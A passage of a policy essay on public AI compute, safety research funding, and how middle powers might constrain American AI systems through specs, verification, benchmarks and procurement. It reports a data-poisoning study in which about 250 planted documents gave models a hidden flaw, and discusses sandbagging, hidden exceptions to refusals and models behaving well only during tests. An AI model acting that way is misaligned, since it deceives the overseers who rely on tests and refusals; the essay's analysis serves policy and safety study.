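The last two rows make their owners look better equipped than they are, because neither is a single cluster. The institute also has only part of the compute in the first row. Even so, OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute as Isambard-AI, and the British pool planned for 2030 would be about 6 per cent of what OpenAI had in 2025. A public laboratory cannot train a frontier model to see whether a new alignment method works on it.

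Much useful research needs far less compute. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden flaw. The number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The finding gives developers a reason to screen their data more carefully, though nobody knows whether it holds for models many times larger. Hazell reports that the partners used Isambard-AI for their data poisoning work.

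The institute also helped run experiments on political persuasion, published in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The way developers refined a model after its main training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, a tradeoff that developers could address directly in a model spec.

These experiments needed chips, but the chips did not have to be British. The Alignment Project, a consortium that the institute leads, is distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems within their intended goals. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic, and Amazon contributes cloud credits. Researchers in such a project can do good work on rented American machines. Publicly owned chips are more useful for experiments that companies would rather not host, such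 as deliberately training a model to misbehave, and for work whose funding must continue if the US government's priorities change.

Other governments reserve little for this purpose. Canada gave its safety institute C$50 million over five years in 2024, while its much larger supercomputing budget serves every field of research. India's $1.25 billion national AI mission initially set aside about 0.2 per cent for "safe and trusted" AI. Such governments could multiply their safety research by reserving a few per cent of the chips they are already buying, which would cost much less than a new data centre.

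Developers can also ignore the results. A company short of chips will readily adopt a safeguard that uses little compute but may reject one that makes its model slower or less capable. Research brings influence when it reduces how much compute or performance developers must give up for safety, and Anthropic's part in the poisoning study suggests that developers are more likely to adopt the results of joint work.

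### Asking for limits on American systems

Forethought has proposed a much more ambitious kind of influence. It assumes that American companies will probably develop *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and that the United States may then dominate the world economically and militarily. Under its proposal, middle powers would first try to keep enough economic and military strength to matter. As a backup, they would press for a superintelligence that refuses to help any government, American or Chinese, take power away from other countries.

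Forethought would start with smaller requests. Middle powers could demand to see the model specs of powerful systems that the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. They should ask now, because their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Forethought would also have them demand a slowdown in AI development if American dominance looked imminent. But it expects Washington to refuse if the technical risks seem low, and even if Washington agreed, a slowdown would only postpone the problem.

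In the optimistic case, the United States could still grow rich and protect itself, and would lose only the option of controlling other countries, which Forethought thinks is not an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and would have no reason to attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their citizens might be poorer than Americans but very well off by today's standards.

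In the pessimistic case, the promise has value only if the United States cannot break it. A later president could retrain the system, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction or send soldiers into the data centre. A binding promise would therefore require Americans to permanently hand over military and political power to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. It expects a gradual transfer instead, with no clear point at which people lose the ability to take back control.

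Verification is hard for the same reason. Inspectors who confirmed that a system had learned to refuse would still have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could overcome it. Forethought compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war". Even confirming the refusal is difficult with today's methods. If testers cannot reliably detect sandbagging, they cannot be sure that a model that refuses to attack an ally in a test would also refuse in a real operation. If 250 documents can plant a hidden flaw in a model, a small group inside a government or company might plant a hidden exception to its refusals.

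The demands differ greatly in how far an ally could check them:

| Demand on the United States | How an ally could check | How Washington could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the specs of models its agencies use | Read them | Keep classified versions secret |
| Make those models follow their specs | Test the same version | Deploy a different version, or retrain it |
| Make military models obey international law | Tests on sample cases, if Washington permits them | Interpret the law itself, or split an operation into harmless-looking tasks |
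| Build a superintelligence that can never help to subjugate another state | No known method | Replace the system |

Even the first demand would face resistance, since the Pentagon has insisted on "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic's refusal of that term shows that a developer may defend limits on its own initiative, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so a limit would have to cover all of them. Published specs would still let allies notice a change in policy, and would give American legislators and journalists a standard to hold the government to.

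Domestic compute contributes little to any of this. The models run on classified American networks, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Essen does not let its host observe them. It would help indirectly, by making the host's goodwill more valuable. Forethought relies more on the chip supply chain, diplomatic support against China and, as a last resort, a credible threat to side with China, which could cut an ally off from the American technology it depends on.

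### Steering developers with benchmarks and contracts

Some critics of national compute programmes argue that governments could influence developers for much less money by writing tests. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with known answers, used to compare models. Developers advertise their scores and train their models to improve them. For years, they reported scores at nearly every major launch on MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that university researchers compiled in 2020. Over that time, scores rose from 44 to over 90 per cent.

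The critics would combine such tests with the state's power to buy and regulate. France's health authority, for instance, could commission 3,000 questions on French medical practice and keep them secret. It could then require a minimum score from any AI that helps with diagnosis, and the state insurer could refuse to pay for systems that fall short. A developer that wanted French hospitals as customers would have to train its models for French medicine. The critics estimate that such a test would cost $10–20 million to build and a few million a year to maintain, and that a national programme would cost about $100 million over five years. At SemiAnalysis' rate, the programme's $20 million a year would cover owning and running roughly 860 GB300 chips.

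The comparison is persuasive, though limited. Nobody could change a frontier model's behaviour with 860 chips, but a government buying AI for 500,000 officials might have considerable influence. At the $4,800 a year per official in the earlier example, it would spend $2.4 billion a year, enough to make a supplier take its contract terms seriously. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest a practical way to use that influence. The AI Security Institute could define how to evaluate models for critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that do the evaluating.

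Benchmarks have probably influenced developers less than rising scores suggest. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6 per cent on a science test in Hausa, a West African language, and GPT-4o scored 71 per cent. But OpenAI worked with outside researchers on those African-language tests for GPT-4o's launch, so the tests mostly measured progress that larger models and more data had already brought. Scores can also rise without the model becoming more useful. In 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting results on a popular programming benchmark because answers had leaked into training data.

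Tests also work better for skills than for values. A developer gains customers by making its model better at French medicine, but may lose some by making it refuse more or disclose more of its own errors, so on values it will do the minimum needed to pass. A model can easily pass a benchmark for honesty or restraint by behaving well only during tests, and to detect this governments would need the deep access that the British institute still lacks.

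The minimum score matters only if the government is prepared to reject a model that fails it. While chips are scarce, a developer can afford to skip a small market, and a health service that relies on one model will be inclined to lower the threshold. Even a model that scores well can become unavailable if Washington orders its developer to withdraw it. A small domestic chip reserve would make the government's purchasing rules more credible, because the government could turn a supplier down and run an open-weight model on its own chips instead.
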